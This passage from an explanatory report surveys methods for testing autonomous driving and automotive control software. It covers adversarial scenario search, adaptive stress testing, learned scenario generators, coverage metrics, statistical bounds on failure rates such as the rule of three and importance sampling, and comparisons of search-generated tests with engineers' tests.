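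2. Cross: it combines the values of each pair into a new scenario, either by taking some values from each parent or by averaging them.
3. Mutate: it changes a few values at random, so that the population can acquire values that neither parent had.
4. Simulate: it runs the new scenarios, and the ones with the lowest margins go into the next generation.

Crossing helps when each parent contains part of a failure. Suppose the car in the illustration brakes at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. One parent has a speed of 12 metres per second, a distance of 20 metres and a dry road. The car needs 18 metres to stop, so the margin is +2. The other parent has a speed of 8 metres per second, a distance of 15 metres and a wet road. The car needs 12 metres, so the margin is +3. A child with the first parent's speed and distance and the second parent's wet road needs 24 metres, so its margin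 is −4 and it fails.

According to Corso and colleagues' survey, evolutionary algorithms can handle very large input spaces, but they rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to converge. They also need many simulations. A population of 50 over 40 generations requires 2,000 simulations. At 25 minutes each, the figure Arrieta gives for realistic test cases, one computer would need almost 35 days.

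Simulated annealing, which several falsification tools use, works on one scenario at a time, changing it at random and keeping the new version if its margin is lower. It sometimes also keeps a version with a higher margin, but the larger the increase, the less likely this is. This lets the search move on from a scenario whose margin is still above zero but would rise with any small change.

Bayesian optimisation puts more computing into the choice of each test so that it needs fewer of them. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of the margin, to the results so far. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted margin and a measure of uncertainty for every scenario that the algorithm has not yet run. One common rule selects the scenario with the lowest value of

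predicted margin − *k* × uncertainty,

where a larger *k* sends more tests into unexplored regions. The algorithm simulates that scenario, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

The three written tests in the illustration lie on a straight line, and a surrogate that continues this line predicts a margin of zero near 13 metres. The rule would probably choose 5 metres next, at the end of the range, rather than 13, because the predicted margin is lower and the uncertainty greater at shorter distances. The algorithm's first run would then end in an unavoidable collision.

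Gaussian processes become slow and unreliable with many parameters or many data points. Some tools therefore use one surrogate for the whole space to pick promising regions and a separate one to search each region. ARIsTEO, one of the competition tools that Khandait and colleagues describe, is designed for systems where a single simulation takes hours. It searches a fast surrogate for inputs that cause failures and runs only those inputs on the original model. If the original passes, the tool uses the result to correct the surrogate and searches again.

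### Adaptive stress testing

A genetic algorithm usually fixes the whole scenario before the run starts. In adaptive stress testing, the search chooses the environment's next action at each time step during the run, with the goal of making the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), and others soon applied it to cars.

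The mathematical form of this game is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state is everything in the simulator at that moment. The action is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator then applies the disturbance, lets the software under test respond, and moves to the next state. The player also receives a reward:

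- at every step before the end, log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of how likely disturbance *x* is in state *s*;
- if the run ends without a failure, −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, or how far the run was from a failure;
- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed bonus, which may be zero.

A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, looks for the moves that give the highest total reward. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the algorithm first learns to cause failures and then looks for the most likely one.

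If the disturbances follow a normal distribution and constants are ignored, one lunge of four standard deviations subtracts 4²/2 = 8 points from the total. Four consecutive disturbances of one standard deviation each subtract 4 × ½ = 2 points altogether. If both sequences end in a collision, the second has the higher total, so the search ranks a pedestrian who drifts into the car's path above one who leaps into it.

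Lee and colleagues contrast their method, adaptive stress testing, with falsification, which searches for the lowest margin. Adaptive stress testing does not give a higher reward for a worse failure. Once it has found a collision, it searches only for a more likely one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At every step, the search set each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity in those directions. It could therefore combine difficult pedestrian behaviour with sensor errors. A run that ended without a collision received a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The likelihood term was based on how far each action was from the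 expected one, in which pedestrians keep their course.

One study compared two algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences. Each run follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, then adds a new branch and finishes with random disturbances. The run's total reward updates the scores of all the branches it used. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose a disturbance based on the current state. Both algorithms found collisions, but deep reinforcement learning found more likely ones with fewer simulator steps.

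The car ran a simple car-following model that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. Koren and colleagues say this was not a safe design, and both algorithms exploited the weakness. The experiment is good evidence that the method works as intended, but weak evidence that it would find unknown faults in mature software.

Many simulators do not expose their internal state. The aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, was a compiled program with hidden memory. Their version of tree search therefore only sets the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure the search finds.

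### Keeping unavoidable and repeated crashes out

Searches also drift towards unavoidable crashes in practice, as in the illustration. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and searched for 25 failures, where coming within half a metre of a pedestrian counted as a failure. In all 25, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

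That search already included the likelihood terms, which help in some cases. If pedestrians step out at 13 metres more often than at 6, the most likely failure in the braking illustration is just below 13.3 metres, where better software could have prevented it. But a collision can be likely under the likelihood model and still be unavoidable. The model may also be crude. Corso, Du and colleagues drew the pedestrians' accelerations from a uniform distribution, which does not match how people walk.

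Another remedy is to change what counts as a failure. In a research talk, Toyota Research Institute of North America argued that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car with an adversary on the road, and that engineers have to specify an "unless". Corso, Du and colleagues took a blame rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper reactions, and counted a collision as a failure only if the car had reacted improperly for more than a fixed share of the run.

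The rule was tested with one car and one pedestrian, using 1,000 runs drawn from each trained search. Without the rule, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the rule, the car had reacted improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, errors in the sensor readings led the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

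A blame rule depends heavily on its settings. For a car approaching a standing pedestrian without accelerating, the safe distance is

speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

With the response time of 0.5 seconds from the braking illustration, this gives the same 13.3 metres. The car always brakes fully after 0.5 seconds, as the rule then requires, so under the rule it is not at fault in any of the collisions. With a response time of zero, which Corso, Du and colleagues used, the car brakes too late under the rule in every collision, including those below 8.3 metres that nothing could have prevented. Neither setting separates the collisions between 8.3 and 13.3 metres from the unavoidable ones.

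Engineers can find that range by replaying each failure with an ideal controller that reacts without delay, and keeping the failure only if that controller stops in time. Lee and colleagues built a similar comparison into the search. Their differential version runs two systems in parallel and looks for the most likely events in which one fails and the other does not. They designed it to compare a new version of a system with an old one, but it also guarantees that the other system avoided every failure the search returns.

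A diversity reward discourages the search from repeating similar failures. Corso, Du and colleagues divided the path of each failed run into the same number of segments, averaged the positions within each segment, and measured the distance between the corresponding points of two runs. The search then received a higher reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. In the scenario with two cars, the 25 failures now included 4 in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 still involved pedestrians who approached the car. This was a single scenario with simple driving software, so the counts don't show how well the reward works elsewhere.

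Researchers have also added penalties for adversaries that break traffic rules. Any such penalty narrows the search, and it is not always obvious whether to include one. Banning illegal manoeuvres rules out absurd attacks, but it also rules out real hazards such as drivers who run red lights.

### Starting from recorded traffic

All these terms are meant to make invented behaviour more realistic. Another approach is to start with real behaviour and change it as little as possible. Rempe and colleagues (2022) did this with STRIVE, a method introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*.

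STRIVE uses a neural network, trained on recorded traffic, that compresses the movements of the vehicles in a scene into a short code and can turn a code back into movements. Small changes in the code produce slightly different but still plausible driving. STRIVE converts a recorded scene into its code and adjusts the code until another vehicle collides with the car under test. It penalizes codes that the network rates as unlikely, which keeps the traffic close to how people drive. Searching over codes is also easier than changing each vehicle's position at every time step, because most such changes would produce jerky or impossible motion.

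STRIVE then searches for a path on which the tested car avoids the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scenario because it is of little use for improving the software. In the braking illustration, this step would keep the scenario with the pedestrian at 10 metres. It would discard the one at 6 metres unless the car could swerve. Finally, STRIVE sorts the remaining scenarios by type of collision.

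The recording supplies the road layout and the other vehicles, so engineers don't have to invent them. It also limits which scenarios the search can find. If no recording contains a tram, changing the code will not add one. A network that has learned from ordinary driving will rate a wrong-way driver as very unlikely, so the penalty steers the search away from that scenario.

### Generators built on diffusion and language models

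STRIVE was an early example of a learned generator. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 studies that used generative models to test driving systems, most of them to create, reconstruct or vary scenarios.

Diffusion models learn to remove random noise that has been added to real examples. After training, they can generate a new example by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A model trained on traffic recordings generates paths for the vehicles in a scene. To make the scene dangerous, developers can add guidance, which shifts the paths slightly at every step to reduce some objective, such as the gap to the tested car. This is a form of adversarial search if the objective is calculated from how the software under test actually behaves. If developers use the assumed behaviour of a standard driver instead, the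 model produces traffic that is hard for drivers in general but may miss the software's weak points.

Some recent models generate much more than paths. Zhou and colleagues describe UMGen (2025), a single model that generates the map, the tested car's motion and the other road users, and Genesis (2025), which generates camera video and matching lidar data. Engineers who use these models have less of the scene to build by hand. Zhou and colleagues regard the evidence for using them in tests where the scene responds to the car as early.

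Song and colleagues write that generative models often perform poorly on under-represented data. Crashes are rare in traffic recordings, so a model trained on those recordings has few examples of the events that testers most want it to produce. Zhou and colleagues add that scenarios written by language models may sound coherent but break physical limits, for example when a vehicle turns more sharply than its steering allows.

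Language models can also carry out the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent tests with their margins. The prompt also included the values of the output signals and the moment at which the smallest margin occurred. The model generated one new test, the simulator ran it, and the result went into the next prompt. The model could use the meaning of input names such as "throttle", which a numerical optimiser cannot do.

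Their tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 competition requirements, judged by how reliably and how quickly each tool found a failure. On six of them, it found a failure in the first simulation of every run. One of these was the speed limit of 120, which random sampling failed to break in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Random sampling failed because ten randomly chosen values will rarely combine a wide-open throttle with almost no braking, whereas a person who knows what a throttle does would press it to the floor.

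The language model did poorly where common sense was less helpful. It found no failure for four requirements, including two about how long the car must stay in a gear after shifting. Random sampling occasionally found violations of both gear requirements, but only after more than 900 simulations on average, and the researchers had stopped the language model at 100 to save money. FReaK, a tool that fits a mathematical surrogate to the system, found violations of both in every run, with fewer than ten simulations on average. The benchmarks are also public and some are years old, so they may have been in the language model's training data. They include a transmission, a fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system and a steam condenser, which are far simpler than a driverless car's software.

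### What people have to supply

All of these methods rely on five things that people provide. The braking example needs all five, even though it has only one parameter to search.

| People supply | In the braking illustration | What a poor choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | the distance at which the pedestrian steps out | the search cannot find a failure that depends on rain if rain is not a parameter |
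| Ranges | 5 to 40 m | a lower limit of 14 m hides every collision, and one of 1 m invites unavoidable ones |
| Simulator | a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s | if the real brakes are weaker, the search reports the wrong boundary |
| Objective function | the distance left over when the car stops | a plain pass or fail gives the search nothing to follow |
| Test oracle | the car must not touch the pedestrian | without a check for needless braking, a car that never moves passes |

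A single temporal logic formula stating the requirement can provide both the objective function and the oracle, but engineers have to write it. Claessen, Smallbone and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, point out that falsification depends on such a formal specification. Adaptive stress testing also needs a model of how likely each disturbance is, built by experts or learned from data. Methods like STRIVE need recordings, and someone has to decide where and when to make them.

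Choosing the parameters includes deciding how an input may change over time. In the transmission example, three brake values spread over 50 seconds cannot describe a driver who pumps the pedal. More values could describe this, but would enlarge the space that the algorithm has to search. Under the competition's rules, participants should choose settings that the problem justifies and that do not build in knowledge of the answer.

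Engineers can also build their knowledge of how to make the system fail into the objective function. ATheNA, another of the competition tools, minimises a weighted average of the automatic margin and a function that an engineer writes by hand. For the 2025 competition, its developers reverse-engineered the system to write one such function for each requirement. The function for breaking the speed limit of 120 favoured a high throttle and little braking. For two of the gear requirements, they gave the automatic margin a weight of zero, so only the handwritten function guided the search.

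## What theory says about coverage and unanticipated failures

The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so running them all quickly becomes impractical. If engineers describe a pedestrian crossing with 20 parameters, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the light and the road surface, and pick five values for each, they get 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, concrete scenarios. At one simulation per second, a computer would need about three million years to run them all. The grid would still be coarse, since it would include only five speeds between 30 and 60 km/h (30, 37.5, 45, 52.5 and 60).

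Formal verification avoids this problem by analyzing a mathematical model of the system, and it can prove that the model contains no failure. Corso and colleagues note that it often can't handle large problems because it considers every possible execution. If testers can only observe a system from outside, proving that it never fails could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs. Testers of complex control software therefore have to either choose a smaller set of situations that they can cover completely or make a statistical claim about the situations they did not test.

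### Covering combinations of a few values

Twenty parameters form 190 pairs. If each parameter has five values, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 4,750 value pairs. The same parameters form 1,140 triples with 125 combinations each, or 142,500 value triples. Each test sets all twenty parameters, so it covers 190 value pairs. Covering all 4,750 takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen. Covering all the value triples takes at least 125 tests, and in practice a few hundred.

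t-way coverage is the share of all value combinations of any *t* parameters that occur in at least one test. Full 2-way coverage means that every value pair occurs somewhere in the suite, and full 3-way coverage means the same for triples. The guarantee is precise: if some combination of *t* or fewer of the listed values always makes the software fail, whatever the other parameters are, then at least one test in the suite will trigger the failure.

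Suppose an emergency braking system fails only at 60 km/h on a wet road in the dark. Full 2-way coverage guarantees a test of each pair of these conditions, but not a test of all three together. If engineers chose the values for 50 tests at random, the tests would cover about 87 percent of the value pairs but only 33 percent of the value triples, so they would miss this failure about two times in three.

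The guarantee also covers only the listed values. In the braking illustration, a suite could test distances of 15, 20 and 30 metres in every combination with the other parameters and still miss the collision at 12 metres. Even when a test includes the dangerous combination, another parameter can prevent the failure. For example, a red light might stop the car before it reaches the pedestrian, so the test never shows how the software handles the dangerous situation.

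t-way coverage therefore rests on a guess about faults, namely that a few values are enough to trigger them. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues argue that testers who want to reveal failures always need some such guess. Without one, nobody can show in general that dividing the scenarios into groups and testing each group works better than picking tests at random.

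They also show how a fixed test can lose its value when the software changes. In their example, a car on a motorway moves into a gap between two other cars, and one software version comes too close to the car in front. The next version keeps a larger safety distance and never changes lane in the same test, so that test no longer exercises the manoeuvre. A search rerun for each version can look for a gap that the new software accepts. Search algorithms don't aim for t-way coverage, although researchers can measure how much of it the resulting tests achieve.

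### What a run of passes proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, a statement the University of York quotes in its guidance on highly automated driving. Engineers can still use tests drawn at random to estimate an upper limit on how often the software fails.

Suppose the software fails in a share *p* of the situations it will meet, and a tester draws *n* situations independently from the same mix. The chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this chance is 5 percent, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

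*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the probability of at least one failure in *n* tests would exceed 95 percent. Testers who see no failures in *n* random tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

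In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to miles driven. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do this.

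That figure is a minimum, because it assumes no one dies during the test. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

The rule also applies to only one fixed version of the system. The York guidance calculates that a system would need to cover 11.6 million km without a collision to demonstrate that it meets a benchmark of one collision every 3.85 million km, which is based on German crash statistics. It adds that testers would have to start again every time they changed the function or its environment.

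The derivation does not apply to tests that someone chose. In the braking illustration, the car hits every pedestrian who steps out closer than 13.3 metres. If an engineer writes 3,000 tests at distances between 15 and 40 metres, all of them pass, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. But the tests would still pass if half of all pedestrians stepped out at 12 metres and were hit. Engineers also repair the software until it passes their tests, so those passes are weaker evidence about other situations.

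Tests chosen by an algorithm have the same problem. A search that finds no failure in 3,000 runs may well be better evidence than 3,000 random passes, because it was designed to find failures. But nobody can derive a failure rate from that result without knowing how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

Driving tests for people are also short and hand-picked. In testimony to the US Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) points out that passing one does not prove someone will be a safe driver, though it is considered an adequate basis for a licence. Examiners can assume a good deal about a person that they can't assume about new software, for instance that someone who merges well can also recognise a bus.

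### Turning a search into a failure rate

Importance sampling lets testers run many more dangerous scenarios than occur in traffic and still estimate the failure rate in traffic. They have to know how likely each scenario was in their test programme and how likely it is on the road. They then weight every failure by the ratio of the two:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*).

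Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if scenario *xᵢ* ended in a failure and 0 otherwise, *P* is the scenario's probability in ordinary traffic, and *q* is the testers' probability of drawing it.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out at close range, and the testers raise this to one in two. They run 1,000 tests, and the only collisions are in 400 of the 500 close-range tests. The raw collision rate is 40 percent. Each collision has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 400 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.8 collisions per 1,000 pedestrians.

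The estimate depends on the traffic model. If three pedestrians in 1,000 step out at close range, the true rate is three times the estimate, and more tests would not reveal the error. The testers must also have some chance of selecting every scenario that can occur and cause a failure. If they never select scenarios with cyclists, the estimate leaves out collisions with cyclists. A genetic algorithm usually provides no value of *q* for the scenarios it generates, so testers can't weight its failures in this way.

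In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated and real cars. Their traffic model, built from recordings of ordinary driving, gives the probability that a vehicle accelerates, brakes or changes lane in each situation. For most of a run, all the vehicles around the tested car follow this model. When a crash becomes possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile move. The simulation records the ratio of the original probability to the altered one at each step, and the product of these ratios is the run's weight.

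Such a network is difficult to train because most driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments, more than 99 percent of the time steps, from the training data and joined up the critical ones. The network's reward depended on the precision of the final estimate, so it did not simply learn to cause as many crashes as possible. In a variant that learned from the traffic it controlled, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

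On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about one run in 6 million in ordinary traffic and one in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, and so did the rates for different types of crash. The researchers could check this because they had also simulated 234 million runs of ordinary traffic. The table compares how many runs each approach needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

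| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 |

The real car, a Lincoln running Autoware, could not be driven through 25 million runs, so the track comparison is less direct than the one in simulation. The run counts also leave out the simulations used to train the network, although the researchers reused one trained environment on a second driving model and still needed about 1,000 times fewer runs.

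Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as one from their simulated ordinary traffic. That traffic model mainly covers two of the six scenario layers, road geometry and moving objects. They say it could include weather if someone collected enough data. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) later objected in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that measures based on distance or time do not specify how much of real life the test conditions cover, and their objection also applies here.

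### Scenario types nobody has recorded

A traffic model or scenario library can also lack a whole type of scenario. Hauer and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem to estimate how much driving data engineers need before they can rule this out. A familiar version of the problem is to work out how many football stickers a collector has to buy, one at a time, to own every sticker in a series. Here, each scenario type corresponds to a different sticker, and each recorded scenario to one purchase.

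Engineers sort their recorded scenarios into types and count how often each occurs. They then add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, assume a probability for it, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. A computer simulates collecting random scenarios until every type has turned up, and repeats this many times. The target is the number of scenarios that was enough in, say, 99 percent of these simulations. If the engineers have recorded more than that and have seen no new type, they can stop collecting.

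In one example with 45 known types of motorway scenario, the target is 46,561 scenarios if a hypothetical missing type makes up one scenario in 10,000. The example's data set of 50,000 scenarios meets that target. If the missing type is ten times rarer, the target rises to 512,982. When the missing type is much rarer than the known ones, the target depends almost entirely on how rare it is. The calculation is then essentially the rule of three adjusted to 99 percent confidence, which gives 4.6 × 10,000 = 46,000 for the one-in-10,000 case.

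Hauer and colleagues interpret the first result as a 99 percent probability that no such type exists. Strictly, it means that if one existed, data of this size would have contained it with 99 percent probability. Many rarer types could still exist. If 50,000 new random scenarios all belong to known types, the rule of three puts the combined share of all unknown types below 6 in 100,000. A fleet that meets a million scenarios a day could still meet up to 60 that belong to unknown types.

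The calculation assumes that the recorded scenarios are independent, though scenarios from the same trip often resemble one another. Engineers also have to choose the hypothetical probability themselves, which Hauer and colleagues concede is difficult. More data from the wrong place does not help either. In their example, more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios typical of mountains. Three of their four data sets are fictional, and the fourth, based on real driving, has only six scenario types. Waymo's check of its own library, which lacked a match for about a quarter of the collisions, is better evidence of how large such gaps can be.

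*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) instead compares the collected scenarios with the operational design domain. Its metrics assess whether the collection covers all relevant aspects of that domain, as a proposed framework for approving automated vehicles requires. If the description of the domain mentions mountains, this comparison could reveal that the collection has no mountain roads before anyone drives on one.

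### Four kinds of unanticipated failure

Some failures come from an unforeseen value within a range that engineers had already written down. Li and colleagues found such a failure in the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator. In one test, at a junction with give-way signs, the car started at 5 metres per second with another vehicle approaching from 27.6 metres away, and it crossed safely. After 2.7 metres of that test, the car was moving at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly this point, the car accelerated less and the two collided. An engineer who had seen the first test pass would have had little reason to write the second.

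An unforeseen combination consists of values or actions that are harmless separately. In one crash that Feng and colleagues' network produced, a vehicle ahead on the right cut in, one behind on the left moved right, and one behind on the right accelerated. Together they boxed in the tested car and caused the crash.

Sometimes the model of the surroundings lacks an element. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo. If a simulator has no kangaroos, neither engineers nor an algorithm can use it to test whether the software detects one.

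The fourth kind of failure comes from a missing or wrong requirement. Li and colleagues note that some test methods define safety only as the absence of collisions. A car that runs a red light and hits nobody passes such a test. Failures of this kind have led to some recalls of cars in service.

| Kind of failure | Engineers' test cases | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen value | Found if someone picks that value, for example by testing near a limit | Can find it within the given ranges |
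| Unforeseen combination | Found through experience or luck, or reliably for up to *t* listed values with full t-way coverage | Can find it if all the parameters are in the model |
| Missing element | Missed until a crash report, a driving log or a colleague draws attention to it | Missed |
| Missing or wrong requirement | Missed unless someone notices the behaviour while reviewing a run | Missed, because the oracle passes the run |

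Search has a clear advantage for the first two kinds only if the objective function guides it towards the failure. Suppose a failure requires particular values of eight parameters, each with five possible values. A random test has one chance in 390,625 of having all eight, so by the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of finding the failure takes about 1.2 million random tests. A search can find the values one by one in far fewer runs if each correct value lowers the margin a little, but it is no better than random sampling if the margin does not change until all eight are right.

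Engineers have an advantage for the other two kinds because they can learn from outside the model. When Waymo's team found vehicles leaving driveways in ways that its scenario library lacked, it added scenarios for them. A test track can also include things nobody put into a simulator, such as a low sun or a worn brake. But until someone discovers what the model leaves out, a hand-written suite will miss it just as the search does.

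### Richer simulators and learned generators

Developers of new simulators can reply that engineers no longer have to think of every element. A generator trained on a large collection of videos may produce an animal on the road that nobody on the team had listed, and a search could then vary where and when it appears. This helps because some elements that would otherwise have been missing become part of unforeseen combinations, which search can find. An element still has to be in the model, but no engineer has to know that it is there.

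However, a larger model takes more work to search. Adding a twenty-first parameter with five values multiplies the number of possible scenarios by five, although it only increases the number of value pairs from 4,750 to 5,250. Song and colleagues found that learned generators also remain weak on rare events.

Estimating a failure rate is harder still, because testers need to know how often each new element occurs. A generator may produce a realistic kangaroo, but importance sampling also requires the probability of meeting one on the roads where the car will drive. If that happens once in a million kilometres, engineers need several million kilometres of recordings to estimate the probability even roughly. Without that estimate, they can use the generated scene to find a fault but not to estimate a failure rate.

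A richer simulator does not supply missing requirements. If it generates a flooded underpass, someone still has to decide whether the car should stop, turn round or drive through. Some requirements are also hard to test in any simulator. Corso and colleagues distinguish requirements that something bad never happens from requirements that something good eventually happens. A single run can show that a car has violated the first kind, but the second kind is harder to test. A car that has waited at a junction for an hour might still move off in the next minute, so engineers have to set a time limit before a test can fail it.

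### When passing a hard test does not imply passing an easier one

Li and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that current testing cannot provide strong enough guarantees for driving systems, partly because most test methods assume that these systems behave consistently. They call an autopilot rational if passing a difficult test means that it will also pass easier versions of it, and determinate if passing a test from one starting point means that it would also pass from every point along the way. The autopilot that crossed the junction safely but crashed when started partway across was not determinate.

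If an autopilot were both rational and determinate, engineers could cover a junction with few tests. Each test has four parameters: the car's speed, its distance from the crossing point, and the distances of a vehicle approaching from the side and a stopped vehicle beyond the junction. Because the autopilot is rational, the engineers would only need to test the shortest distances to the other two vehicles at which a safe crossing is possible, and because it is determinate, they would only need to start the car at its greatest distance from the crossing point. If its braking and acceleration also varied steadily with speed, they could divide the speeds into intervals, run one test at each boundary, and calculate the share of cases these tests cover.

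The researchers tested eight openly available autopilots. Five were not rational, seven were not determinate in braking, and none were determinate in acceleration. For example, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it was already braking from 30. A car at that speed covers 26 metres in just under a second, so part of the difference may be the system's response time, which a car that is already braking does not need again. Testers would still have to add a parameter for whether the car is already braking.

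These results weaken arguments based on either method. Engineers who choose a few representative cases assume that similar cases will have the same outcome, and teams that search for the hardest scenarios may assume that easier ones are safe. The study does not show how common such inconsistencies are in commercial systems, since the eight autopilots include simple ones that come with simulators.

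Random sampling does not depend on either property. The rule of three works for an erratic system as long as the tests come from the right mix of situations, and importance sampling works if the weights are correct. The obstacle is the amount of testing required. Li and colleagues put the required failure rate at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and showing that a system meets it would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure. If testers could achieve the roughly 2,000-fold saving that Feng and colleagues found on the simulated motorway, they would need about 150,000 hours, which many computers running in parallel could manage.

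Li and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong for statistical claims about a stated traffic model, but convincing for guarantees about real roads, which no model fully describes. They recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in end-to-end AI systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions.

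## Controlled comparisons of generated tests with engineers' tests

In theory, search should find more unforeseen values and combinations than handwritten tests, as long as the objective function leads it towards the failure. Researchers can check this by running both kinds of test on the same software, ideally with the same budget, the same test oracle, and real faults that neither side knew about. Every available comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Most concern conventional control software, such as engine and train controllers, and several are more than eight years old.

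### Execution times in engine control software

Control software has to send its commands on time. If a module in an engine controller normally finishes in 60 microseconds but takes 130 for one unusual combination of inputs, the engine may get a command too late. Testers therefore look for the inputs that make a module run longest. This task suits search because execution time can serve as the objective function, so nobody has to turn a requirement into a formula first. The algorithm runs the module, times it and keeps the inputs that took longest.

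Pohlheim and Wegener (1999), in *Testing the Temporal Behavior of Real-Time Software Modules using Extended Evolutionary Algorithms*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the longest execution times of six modules of an engine control system at DaimlerChrysler. The algorithm kept several populations of inputs, each with a different search strategy, that competed for limited resources. The modules ran on the processor that the vehicles would later use, and hardware timers measured each run. The developers had already searched for the longest times with systematic tests.

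| Module | Lines of code | Input parameters | Longest time, developers' tests | Longest time, evolutionary search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zr2 | 41 | 18 | 67.2 µs | 69.6 µs | +3.6% |
| t1 | 119 | 18 | 108.4 µs | 120.8 µs | +11.4% |
| mc1 | 98 | 17 | 108.4 µs | 112.0 µs | +3.3% |
| mr1 | 81 | 32 | 64.0 µs | 68.8 µs | +7.5% |
| k1 | 39 | 14 | 57.6 µs | 59.6 µs | +3.5% |
| zk1 | 56 | 9 | 54.0 µs | 58.4 µs | +8.1% |

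The search found a longer execution time than the developers did for every module, although it had no information about the code. The difference can be large enough to exceed a safety margin. If the developers had added 10 percent to their longest time for t1, they would have allowed 119.2 microseconds, but the search found an input that takes 120.8.

Pohlheim and Wegener don't report how many tests the search and the engineers each ran, so the search may have benefited from more attempts. They don't give the modules' time limits either, so the longer times may not have broken any requirement. The true maximum could be higher still, because a measured time is only a lower bound on it.

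*Evolutionary Testing of Temporal Correctness* (1998) reports a similar result for programs with up to 1,511 lines and 843 input parameters. The search found longer maximum and shorter minimum execution times than either random or systematic testing. Both papers recommend combining the methods. A search for long execution times doesn't check whether the module's output is correct, so someone still has to write tests for that.

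### Worst cases for a compressor controller

A continuous controller moves a physical device to a desired position or speed and holds it there. In *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) tested a controller for an automotive air compressor at Delphi, a car parts supplier where two of the five authors worked. The controller was still a model of 443 blocks, connected to a simulation of the compressor.

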